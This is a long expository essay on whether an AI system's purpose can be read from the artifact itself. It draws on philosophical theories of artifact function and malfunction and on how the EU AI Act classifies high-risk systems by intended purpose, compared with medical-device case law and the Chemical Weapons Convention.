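# Whether an AI system's purpose can be read from the artifact itself

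## What it means to say that a thing is for something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry gives the standard philosophical definition of an artifact as an object that someone makes intentionally to accomplish some purpose. This includes software as well as physical objects. An artifact's function is what it is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do or could do. Organs have functions too, and much of the theory of function began with them.

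People easily recognize that a kettle is for boiling water. It is harder to say what an object is for when it has many uses and the answer has important consequences, as it does under the EU's AI Act, where an AI system's legal class depends mainly on its intended purpose. A language model can draft a contract or grade an essay, but it is hard even to say what sort of fact would make either task its purpose.

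### Five statements that sound alike

A household iron holding a kitchen door open does several things: it presses on the floor, blocks a draught and, if plugged in, warms the air. A heart likewise pumps blood and makes a sound with every beat, but only the pumping is its function, even though doctors find the sound useful. The philosopher Artiga makes the same point about the noise of a laptop fan in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*.

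The list of things the iron can do is much longer, since it includes things that will never happen. The iron could scorch a table or crack walnuts. In *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, Scheele (2006) gives the example of an electric drill, which can bore into a wall or hold down a stack of papers, and concludes that the number of possible uses is unlimited. So even a complete list of a thing's capacities does not show what the thing is for.

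If someone uses the iron as a doorstop for an afternoon, that is a fact about the person, not about what the iron is for. Likewise, a coin is still a coin when somebody turns a screw with it. Even a common use can leave a thing's function unchanged. People routinely stand on chairs, as Scheele notes, but someone who falls off a swivel chair while doing so has nobody else to blame, whereas the owner of a car that won't start may blame the manufacturer or the mechanic.

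An iron is for pressing clothes, even if it has never been switched on or is being used to hold a door open. But use can change an artifact's function. Scheele thinks the function will soon change if everyone uses the artifact in a way its designer did not intend, and Artiga gives the example of aspirin, once a painkiller and now mainly a drug against blood clots. Theories of function disagree about how much use is needed, and by whom.

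Finally, a thing may pursue a goal of its own. An iron doesn't, but a chess computer might, and so might an AI agent (a program that chooses a series of actions towards some end). When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, it used an attack whose purposes, Dennett (1996) writes in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, were all too evident to Kasparov in retrospect. Those were purposes within the game. Whether IBM built the machine to advertise its hardware or to advance research, the moves would have looked the same.

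Some philosophers doubt that a machine's goals are ever its own. *Machine Intentions* sets out an argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. Even if that argument is right, a machine's goal can differ from its function. If a designer means a program to win at chess but gets the scoring rule wrong, the program may spend its games trying to capture pawns.

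### Malfunction

A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so only a thing that is supposed to do something can malfunction. Scheele compares two cars that have each lost a capacity. One can no longer move, which is a malfunction. The other has a new, cleaner engine and can no longer heat the planet as fast, which nobody would call a malfunction, because heating the planet is not what a car is for.

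Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, defines a malfunction as an artifact's failure to perform an intended function that is physically possible to perform, when a competent operator tries to use it for that function in the conditions it was designed for. By this definition, a car with an empty tank is not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer operated by a two-year-old. A malfunction can occur because a locksmith cut a key from metal that is too soft, or because an engineer designed a fuel tank that explodes on impact.

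The same physical laws apply to a broken machine as to a working one, so physics alone can't show that a machine is malfunctioning. Some philosophers conclude that malfunction exists only in the way people talk. Baker disagrees and holds that malfunctions are as real as telephones, although neither would exist in a world without beings who have intentions. Both sides accept that the arrangement of a machine's particles does not by itself determine what counts as working properly.

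Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, trace a short program from its specification, which is to compute the factorial of a whole number, to its code. The program returns 1 if the input is 0. Otherwise it multiplies the input by its own result for the next number down, so an input of 4 gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. If the programmer types a plus sign instead of the multiplication sign, the computer works out 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 for the same input and prints 11. It has carried out every line correctly, and the program is correct for anyone who wanted one more than the sum of the numbers up to 4. The mistake appears only when someone compares the program with its specification.

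Floridi and colleagues go further and conclude that a copy of a program cannot fail to do its job in the way a worn screwdriver can. They argue that the error is in the design, which the copy follows exactly. Whether to call this a malfunction or a design error seems partly a choice of words. Either judgment requires the specification, which the code might not contain.

*Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) summarises a more radical version of the argument, from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke invented an operation, "quaddition", that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 once the numbers pass some limit. If a machine that has only ever handled small numbers receives larger ones and prints 5, it could be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine, and its past outputs fit both descriptions. Kripke held that no physical feature of the machine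 could settle which it is, though other philosophers dispute this. It is hard to dispute the weaker claim that a record of outputs does not show that the last one was an error unless something else determines what the machine was supposed to compute.

### What a theory of function has to explain

There are three main theories of where an artifact's function comes from: the intentions of its makers and users, its contribution to a larger system that contains it, or the effect for which people selected or kept things of its kind. Comparing them requires some agreement about what such a theory should do. Artiga lists tests that have wide support, though critics have attacked each of them.

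Three of the tests apply to both hearts and hammers. A theory should distinguish a thing's function from its side effects, such as a laptop fan's cooling from its whirring. It should set a standard, so that a fan that no longer cools counts as having failed. It should also help explain why the thing exists and has the structure it has. The fan's cooling, unlike its whirring, explains why it is in the laptop and why its blades have that shape.

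The first artifact of a new kind can have a function. Gideon Sundback's first zipper was for joining two edges of cloth, even though there was no earlier zipper for it to copy. Some philosophers would accept that a prototype that doesn't work has no function, but Artiga finds it natural to imagine Sundback holding an early model, knowing what it is for and that it does not yet do it.

A thing can also have a function that neither it nor anything like it has ever performed. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for protection against the evil eye. When Ali Razeghi announced in 2013 that he had built a time machine, newspapers doubted that it worked, but not what it was for. The homeopathic remedy Oscillococcinum has a dilution that amounts to one part duck offal in 10<sup>400</sup> parts water. Artiga points out that scientists who call it useless are assuming that its function is to treat illness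 and objecting that it cannot do so. Amulets and ineffective medicines are so common that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denying them functions is much less plausible than denying functions to failed prototypes.

Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Baker agrees that an amulet has a function but will not say that it malfunctions, because what it is for is physically impossible. Artiga thinks this goes too far, because the amulet is supposed to have a certain effect and can be judged by it. The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas would add that a thing has a function only if there is some support for ascribing it. Without such a rule, it seems, a tea bag could have the function of taking someone to the moon. Artiga replies that the rule excludes too much, since a phone with a wrecked motherboard would then have no function and so could not be malfunctioning.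 The same dispute would arise over a hiring tool that ranks applicants no better than chance.

Artiga also hopes for a theory that gives "function" a single sense and draws no sharp line between artifacts and living things, since roses, after centuries of breeding, are partly both. But he ranks the single sense below the other requirements, because lacking it makes a theory less tidy, whereas failing to distinguish functions from side effects is a serious flaw.

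### Code, weights, model and system

Source code, such as the factorial program, is text that a reader who knows the programming language can follow line by line. A language model has source code too, but it mostly specifies how many layers of arithmetic the network has and how results pass from one layer to the next. The arithmetic also uses numbers called weights, often billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network does well on some measure, which at first is usually how well it predicts the next piece of a text. Two networks with the same code but different weights can behave quite differently.

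"Model" and "system" are harder to define because people use them loosely. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found no clear and consistent distinction between the two, and proposed one. They define an AI model as the weights and the network's design, and an AI system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts.

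To decide whether a doubtful item is part of the model, Sun and colleagues ask whether the model needs it to produce outputs, whether training changes it, and whether it normally stays fixed afterwards. Weights meet all three conditions. A user's question meets none of the conditions that would make it a lasting part of the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a firm can place ahead of whatever the user types. It can change a product's behaviour a great deal, but it belongs to the system and does not change the weights.

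The difference can determine who is to blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, reasoning that components of the app had drawn out the behaviour.

### One model, three firms

Suppose a developer publishes a language model for anyone to download, and three firms download it. None of them changes the weights, so their copies are identical. A recruitment firm builds its copy into a product that ranks job applicants. A cookery website uses its copy to translate recipes. The third firm puts its copy on a server and never runs it.

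| | Recruiter's copy | Cookery site's copy | Stored copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it does | Ranks applications | Translates recipes | Takes up disk space |
| What it can do | Rank, translate and much else | The same | The same, once someone runs it |
| What someone uses it for | Hiring | Publishing recipes | Nothing |
| What it is for | Open | Open | Open |
| What goal it pursues itself | Open | Open | None while idle |

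Several answers to the question of what each copy is for have some appeal, so it remains open. Each copy might be for whatever its firm does with it, or all three, including the stored one, might be for whatever the developer had in mind. Or the recruiter's system might be for ranking applicants while the model inside it has no purpose that specific. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) draws on an account by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, on which artifacts designed to do the same thing can still differ in identity if they operate in social settings with different norms. On that account, the recruiter and the cookery site could have different artifacts, however similar their files are.

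Malfunction is just as hard to identify from the weights alone. Suppose the weights lead the model to favour job applicants who list rowing as a hobby. In the recruiter's product, this looks like a fault. The cookery site's copy has the same tendency, but nobody there has reason to call it a fault or occasion to notice it.

What determines the purpose of one of these copies is a separate question from what counts as evidence of that purpose. Answering the first means identifying the facts that make it true that the copy is for ranking applicants, for translating, or for nothing. Answering the second means identifying the facts that would give an inspector good reason to believe one of these. For example, a birth certificate is good evidence of a person's age, but an error on the certificate doesn't change how old the person is.

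Artiga observes the same division among theories of function. His own theory concerns what it is to have a function, and he sets the work of Houkes and Vermaas somewhat apart because it mainly concerns when people are right to ascribe one. On his view, for example, a totem pole has the function of strengthening a group's identity, even though the people who used it probably did not know this and so would probably not have ascribed that function to it.

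An inspector of the recruiter's copy could consult the sales brochure, the standing instructions, the records of use and the weights. Any of these might be evidence of the copy's purpose, and some might also help give the copy its purpose. For the stored copy, the inspector may have only a disk. If the inspector finds no purpose on the disk, either the copy has a purpose that left no readable trace there, or it has none.

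## How risk rules sort products by intended purpose

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk AI system must meet strict requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems are exempt from these requirements. A system's class depends mainly on its "intended purpose", a term lawmakers took from product-safety law.

Article 3(12) of the Act defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and other statements, and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) ask providers to leave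 no ambiguity about the intended purpose.

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect, given how people behave. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might foresee that some manager will run the CVs of existing staff through it to decide whom to dismiss. The provider of a high-risk system has to plan for such misuse. But foreseeing a misuse does not make it part of the intended purpose, just as Scheele's swivel chair is not for standing on, even if many people use one that way.

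### Two routes to high-risk status

Suppose a firm sells a program that reads the applications for a job, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants by score. The firm's brochure is aimed at recruiters, and none of its other documents suggests any other use.

The firm first has to check whether the program is an AI system under the Act. To qualify, the program must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A program that learned its scoring from past applications does this, but a spreadsheet that adds up points by a recruiter's own formula probably does not.

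Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Annex I lists the legislation. The AI must either be such a product itself or be intended as a safety component of one, and the product must need a check by an outside body before sale. Article 6(1) does not cover the CV ranker, because no law in Annex I covers recruitment software.

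Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each heading has a closed list of uses, so a system can belong to one of these areas without being high-risk. The employment list includes recruiting and selecting people. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example, and *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the draft guidelines name tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. The CV ranker is therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies.

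Similar software can fall inside or outside these lists. According to the European Commission, a system for judging whether companies are creditworthy is not high-risk, but one for judging individuals is. An accounting firm's AI for detecting money laundering stays outside the law-enforcement category if the firm uses it to meet its own legal obligations, but could fall inside if the firm did the same work on behalf of the police. A system at a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph is not high-risk, but it becomes a remote identification system if it also compares the face with a criminal database. The two border systems differ in what they connect to, even if they use the same face-matching model.

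For the Annex III route, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". A program that ranks CVs is classified the same way even if a recruiter reads every CV afterwards, because human review does not change what the ranking is for. The provider must classify the program before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

If the firm split the program into one module that extracted skills from the CVs, another that scored them and a third that sorted the scores, officials would still treat the combination as a single system with a single purpose.

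### The filter and its exception for profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that has only a minor role in a decision. The provider must show that the system's intended task is one of four kinds. The examples in the table come from the European Commission and the Act's preamble.

| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | Why the CV ranker does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | A score is a judgement of the applicant |
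| Improving the result of completed human work | Polishing a text that a person has already drafted | No person has assessed the applicants yet |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | It assesses applicants, not earlier decisions |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | It evaluates each case itself |

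A system has to meet only one of the four conditions for the filter to apply, and there is no separate test of how dangerous the system is. But the Commission says the conditions must be read narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

Even a system that meets one of the conditions for exemption stays high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The CV ranker does this, so it would stay high-risk even if the firm found a way to call the ranking preparatory. In a less obvious example from the Commission, a company uses AI to check whether its hiring decisions depart from its past pattern. That use might qualify for the exemption, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling, so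 the exemption doesn't apply.

The exception is worded in terms of what a system does, since it applies where the system "performs profiling". In practice, purpose also matters, because the European Commission tells providers to ask whether the system is intended to evaluate personal aspects of someone. The Commission notes that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, as this depends on the purpose of the sorting.

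If the firm limited its program to removing duplicate applications and filing the rest by vacancy, it could probably use the filter. The firm would have to write down its reasons before selling the program, including why the program does not profile anyone, and register the program in an EU database. A national authority could then ask to see the written reasons.

### When the rules apply

The firm does not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal, which published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. Secondary accounts disagree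 about the adoption date, perhaps because Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June.

If a firm lawfully sells its first copy of a CV ranker before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

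The guidelines are late too. Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In early September, the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, still referred to the guidelines as a draft.

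A final version would not be binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Digital Health Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026), from the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists intended purpose among the important matters the draft leaves unresolved.

### What counts as evidence of purpose

The brochure, instructions and technical documentation were enough to classify the CV ranker without inspecting the program itself. The European Commission also looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies, but its list of materials does not include the model's weights. The technical documentation is the closest of these materials to the program because it describes how the program works, but the provider writes it too.

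Once a system has been classified as high-risk, Article 74 of the Act lets authorities demand its source code if they need it to check that the system meets the requirements, and if tests and documents have not been enough to establish this.

The provider's documents may determine a system's purpose, as a signed will makes somebody an heir whatever the dead person privately wanted, or they may only be evidence of it, as a birth certificate is evidence of age. Article 3(12) has elements of both. If the provider's intention determines the purpose, a brochure is evidence of that intention and may be misleading. If the purpose is whatever the provider has specified, a firm's private hope that recruiters will buy its "document sorter" is irrelevant until it appears in a document. The wording favours the second reading, since it refers to the use "as specified in the information supplied by the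 provider".

Under either reading, a provider cannot avoid the requirements just by writing one convenient sentence. The Commission would disregard a ban on recruitment use in the terms of service if the firm's advertising promoted that use, and it has a broader rule for systems sold for almost any task. National authorities can also reassess a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements. Still, a regulator who overrules the terms of service because of an advertisement is comparing two documents from the same firm.

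### The brain recorder and the wristband

EU law has classified medical products by purpose for decades. The former Medical Devices Directive covered articles "intended by the manufacturer to be used for human beings" for purposes such as diagnosing disease or investigating a physiological process, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). The regulation that replaced it defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does, with a similar list of labels, instructions and sales materials.

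The Court tested the idea in *Brain Products* (case C-219/11). According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the dispute was about ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Its Dutch manufacturer, BioSemi, sold it to researchers in cognitive science and stated that it was not for diagnosis or treatment, so it carried no CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. A competitor, Brain Products, sued. It argued that ActiveTwo was a medical device whatever BioSemi intended and needed certification as one, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*.

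Brain Products had a reasonable argument. The directive's list of purposes included investigating a physiological process, without mentioning medicine, and recording brain signals is one way to do that. But the Court ruled in 2012 that a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, sports equipment that measures how an organ works would need medical certification too. After this ruling, a recorder sold to laboratories and a physically identical one sold to hospitals could belong to different legal classes.

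An Advocate General, who advises the Court, proposed a limit in an opinion on the same directive. According to the law firm William Fry, he thought that a product which by its nature serves only medical purposes should count as a medical device even if its manufacturer does not describe it as one. But he did not want objective factors to decide every case, because that would make it impossible to market products designed for research.

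In *Snitem* (C-329/16), the Court ruled in 2017 on a program that helped doctors spot drug interactions and excessive doses. Taylor Wessing (2018) explains that the Court treated such a program as a medical device but added that use in a medical setting is not enough, since the manufacturer must intend a specifically medical purpose and the program's action also matters.

The Court gave the product itself more weight on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a case about blank plastic wristbands on which hospitals can print a patient's details. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's advertising cited statistics on medical errors and said that wristbands help staff to give the right drug to the right patient. The Court disregarded the statistics because they did not describe a use of the wristbands. The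 remaining use was identification, which a name badge could do equally well. The Court also held that the manufacturer's description can't settle the matter alone, because a medical device must both have a stated medical purpose and be objectively capable of a medical function.

For medical devices, examining the product can defeat a manufacturer's claim. The AI Act's rule for the uses in Annex III has no such condition. A CV ranker that did no better than chance would still be high-risk, because its provider intends it for selecting applicants. That seems sensible for a law about harm, since rejected applicants miss out on the job whether or not the scores mean anything. The rule also fits Artiga's view that a useless remedy can still be for treating illness.

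### Rules that also look at the thing itself

The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on medical devices, 21 CFR 801.4, defines a device's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Their statements and the circumstances in which they distribute the device can both show this intent. Since 2021 the rule has explicitly mentioned the device's "design or composition" as well. If a company sold a brain recorder "for research only" but fitted it with alarms for a hospital ward, the agency could use the alarms as evidence against the label.

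The agency does not conclude that a company intends an unapproved use of an approved device solely because the company knows that doctors use it that way. The rule separates intent from design more clearly than Article 3(12) does. Somebody's intent determines the use, and the design is one sign of that intent.

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The definition depends on purpose because many chemicals have both permitted and prohibited uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. A fixed list of forbidden substances would have to either ban chlorine for every use or leave it unrestricted, and would miss any poison invented later.

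Chemicals are allowed for peaceful purposes only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory can plausibly say it keeps a few milligrams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks. If a government has tonnes of it, inspectors can reject that explanation without finding a written plan of attack. Type and quantity can therefore show that a stated purpose is false, even when they don't show the real one. Inspectors can learn much less from a tank of chlorine at a waterworks, because the amount a city needs for its water would also be enough for a weapon.

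The AI Act now has some tests of this kind too. The European Union's July 2026 regulation changed the definition of a safety component, which matters for the Annex I route. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, whatever it is for. Software that tunes a lift's motor to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it would count if a fault in it could injure passengers. Purpose still plays some part in this second test, because software has to be for something before it can fail.

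The same regulation banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Providers may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. They also may not sell one whose design, training or capabilities make that result foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, unless it has adequate safeguards. An inspector would have to study the system or try it out to check this second condition, because the provider's marketing can't settle it. For deployers, the ban depends on their own purpose rather than the provider's. A person who sets out to make such an image breaks the ban even if the system was sold for retouching photographs, but a person who produces one by accident does not.

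## Purpose as what makers and users intend

The EU's rules on sexual images depend partly on what a provider or deployer intends, and everyday judgments about what things are for also depend partly on intentions. A kettle seems to be for boiling water because somebody meant it to do that. Philosophers who generalize this idea hold an intentionalist theory of function.

In the simplest version of this view, which Artiga sets out before criticising it, a thing has the function F if and only if someone designs, makes or uses it intending it to do F. One person's intention is enough. This definition covers many ordinary objects, but it offers no way to choose between a designer and a user who intend it to do different things.

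### Defenders of the simple theory

*Social Ontology* (Searle, 2006) separates features of the world that exist independently of people, such as mass and photosynthesis, from features that depend on people. The philosopher John Searle puts functions in the second group because people impose them on objects. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003) examines Searle's main example, the screwdriver. The object would have the same mass, wood and metal whatever anyone thought about it, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one.

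On this view, there is still a fact about whether an object is a screwdriver, just as there is about whether a piece of paper is a ten-dollar bill, so function isn't a matter of opinion. But a screwdriver turns screws because of its shape and material, whereas people can buy things with a bill only because they collectively accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Here the rule is that paper from a certain government office counts as money in the United States. Searle calls this second kind of function a status function.

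In a 1991 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Neander holds that a designer can give an object a function just by choosing it for some effect and expecting, or merely hoping, that it will work. On her view, an artifact can acquire a function immediately, whereas an organ needs a long evolutionary history. For example, someone who knocks in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel the function of hammering.

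Baker holds that intention helps determine both what an object is and what it is for. Two pieces of wood and a piece of steel make up a hammer only if they have the right shapes and someone intends them for pounding.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that people have a special authority over the kinds of artifact they create, which protects them from some sorts of error. The inventor of a new kind of artifact can't be wrong about what makes something one of that kind in the way a chemist can be badly wrong about what makes something gold, because the inventor's own concept sets the standard. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, compares the inventor on this view to a parent choosing a child's name.

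The inventor can still fail to build the thing, since Thomasson requires a "largely successful" intention. She also thinks that more than function matters in classifying artifacts. People use both sponges and paper towels to wipe up spills, but they normally rinse the sponge and throw the paper towel away.

### Whims, impossible functions and effects that nobody intends

The simple theory can explain the function of Gideon Sundback's first zipper, since he knew what he wanted it to do even before it worked. Amulets and bug zappers also get their functions from what people intend them to do. People buy bug zappers to reduce the number of mosquitoes, though Artiga mentions evidence that they are not very good at this and might even attract more mosquitoes.

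If intentions were enough to give objects functions, functions would be too easy to create. Artiga imagines sitting at home and deciding that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest. To stop this thought from giving the tower a new function, he requires the person to have some control over the object. Deliberately leaving the object alone can count as control. If a gardener knows that a neighbour is allergic to some wild plants and chooses not to cut them, the plants acquire the function of annoying the neighbour.

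Requiring control over an object does not rule out every whimsical claim about its purpose. Koslicki describes someone who hangs a pen by a window and declares it to be a thermometer. This person has full control of the pen, but it seems more natural to say that the declaration failed than that the pen is now a useless thermometer. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, makes a similar objection with a mad designer who builds a "spacecraft" out of matchsticks. The designer lacks any reason to think that a spacecraft made of matchsticks could work.

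Many of a maker's intentions also have nothing to do with function. A company may produce a phone to increase its market share, but *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) points out that this doesn't put the phone in a class of "market-share-enlargers" along with cars and laptops. *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (Vaesen, 2011) adds ease of manufacture, looks and compatibility with other products to these intentions. Microsoft Word and OpenOffice Writer have the same function, preparing documents, but embody different intentions. Microsoft keeps Word's source code closed to protect its trade secrets, while the openness of Writer's code expresses its users' commitment to free software.

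The simple theory also leaves out functions that nobody intended. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "latent function" for a consequence that helps a social system adjust or adapt but that the people involved neither intend nor recognise. A totem pole, for example, has the latent function of strengthening a group's identity. Artiga notes that anthropologists and sociologists need this concept because otherwise they would stop investigating a custom once they found it had no obvious purpose.

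Software could have latent functions too. Suppose employers keep buying a CV ranker mainly because it spares managers the discomfort of rejecting people themselves, though nobody has noticed this. A sociologist might reasonably call sparing managers that discomfort one of the product's functions, but an intentionalist has to call it a side effect, even though it explains why the product continues to sell. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton considers the maker's-intention view fatally flawed and looks for functions in an artifact's history instead. An intentionalist could reply that "function" means something different in sociology, but this gives up on a single sense for the word.

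### Use plans and the ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas keep the link with intention but add conditions that exclude the pen and the matchsticks. They begin with the use plan, a series of considered actions in which someone handles objects to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, a person puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds and so on. This is a use plan for the grounds as well as for the coffee maker.

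On their account, designing mainly means working out such a plan and communicating it to other people. It may or may not include describing a new object, so someone who discovers a new way to use an old drug and tells others about it is a designer, even if someone else makes the pills.

Their theory of function is called ICE, for intention, causal role and evolution. It gives the conditions under which a person is justified in ascribing a function to an artifact, always relative to a particular use plan and a particular body of evidence. For a coffee maker, the conditions are:

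- **Intention:** The person believes that the machine can brew coffee, and that the plan achieves its goal partly because of this capacity.
- **Causal role:** The person can justify both beliefs with the evidence.
- **Evolution:** The person has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held the beliefs.

De Ridder explains that an engineer's evidence will typically include scientific theory and prototype tests, while a new user may have only the words on the package. If such limited evidence didn't count, only engineers could say what a coffee maker is for.

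The plan separates functions from side effects. A car makes noise on every journey, but nobody's plan for getting to work succeeds because of the noise. An object can also have several functions if people use it in different plans. People take a high dose of aspirin occasionally to relieve pain, or a lower dose every day to prevent blood clots. For Houkes and Vermaas, the same tablet is a painkiller in the first plan and a blood thinner in the second.

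Some plans for using an object have more standing than others. A screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, though people open cans with it, because only its use for turning screws has the backing of a community and its recognised designers. This partly answers Kroes's question to Searle about why designers' intentions should count for more than those of users or producers. The question arises because Searle agrees that a coin isn't a screwdriver even when it turns a screw, and the obvious explanation is that the coin's designers meant it to be money.

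De Ridder finds an answer in how people rely on designers. Suppose a car starts every morning for a year, and the sound of its engine regularly puts a child to sleep. If one day the car won't start, its owner has a stronger complaint than if the child stays awake, although past experience supports both expectations equally well. The complaint is stronger because competent engineers built the car to provide transport, and society gives buyers a right to trust them about this.

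### How the ICE theory fares

The Eiffel Tower is no longer a problem, because the person at home has no plan for birds, has no evidence that one would work, and has told nobody. The pen and the matchstick spacecraft fail for lack of evidence. Market share is excluded too, since increasing the manufacturer's sales is not what makes a user's plan for making a phone call succeed.

Sundback was justified in ascribing a function to his first zipper once he had grounds for thinking it would work and had explained its use to someone. Read literally, the third condition implies that he would not have been justified if he had kept a working zipper secret. The simple theory gives a more natural answer in that case.

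Functions that an object cannot perform are a harder case. A pharmacologist has no justification for believing that a homeopathic remedy treats illness, but a customer who has heard from a trusted pharmacist that it does may have some, because testimony counts as evidence. The customer would then be justified in ascribing that function to the remedy, while the pharmacologist would not. This result is acceptable in a theory of when people may ascribe functions, but it doesn't settle what the remedy is for.

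Broken artifacts caused a similar problem. In an example from De Ridder, a practical joker removes the microphone from someone's phone. Until the owner finds out, they can still believe that the phone transmits speech. Afterwards they no longer believe this, so under the original conditions they could no longer say that the phone is for conversation. De Ridder therefore changes the first condition to a belief that the artifact has *or should have* the capacity. This would also answer Artiga's complaint about the phone with a wrecked motherboard. But unless facts about the designer's plan can explain the word "should", the revised condition assumes part of what the theory of function was supposed to explain.

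The ICE theory does not cover latent functions, such as a totem pole's strengthening of group identity, because nobody devised or communicated a plan to use the pole that way. Houkes and Vermaas limit their analysis to technical artifacts, such as screwdrivers and phones, and leave it to others to decide whether social artifacts fit. They also argue that existing etiological theories, which can accommodate the totem pole, fail for technical artifacts.

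The ICE conditions state when people are justified in ascribing a function to an artifact, so they belong with the question of evidence. But Houkes and Vermaas also use them to say what an artifact is. Roughly, a manufactured tablet is a blood thinner if swallowing it is part of a communicated plan in which people justifiably ascribe that function to it. If so, evidence helps make the tablet a blood thinner, rather than only showing that it is one. It would then seem that if a new trial discredited the evidence, aspirin would stop being a blood thinner, though most people would probably say that it had never worked.

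### When users overrule the maker

Koslicki discusses two cases in which users, rather than makers, seem to determine what an artifact is. In one, the philosopher Hilary Kornblith imagined that the first maker of carabiners, the metal clips that climbers use, intended them for something quite different (Koslicki suggests emergency brass knuckles), but that every later user has treated them as clips. Kornblith thinks the maker could not insist that he knows what they really are just because he made them.

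The other case is the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell apparently first intended as an aid for people with impaired hearing. If the maker's intention decides the matter, every telephone since then has been a hearing aid. Koslicki considers four ways for an intentionalist to avoid this conclusion:

- Bell's real intention was more general, perhaps to convert sound into electronic signals. But this seems to misdescribe what he had in mind.
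- Users added a second function to the first. But then telephones and modern hearing aids belong to the same kind, with the hearing aids closer to what Bell wanted.
- Either makers or users can determine the function. But this gives no answer when they disagree.
- Users created a new kind of artifact when they began to use Bell's device for long-distance calls. The philosopher Simon Evnine has developed this reply, which applies if the new practice becomes established.

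Koslicki thinks the fourth reply deserves the most attention, but she doubts that makers and users together can settle every case. For example, the inventor and all later users of an amulet may agree that it wards off evil spirits, and all be mistaken.

### Whose intention counts for a trained model?

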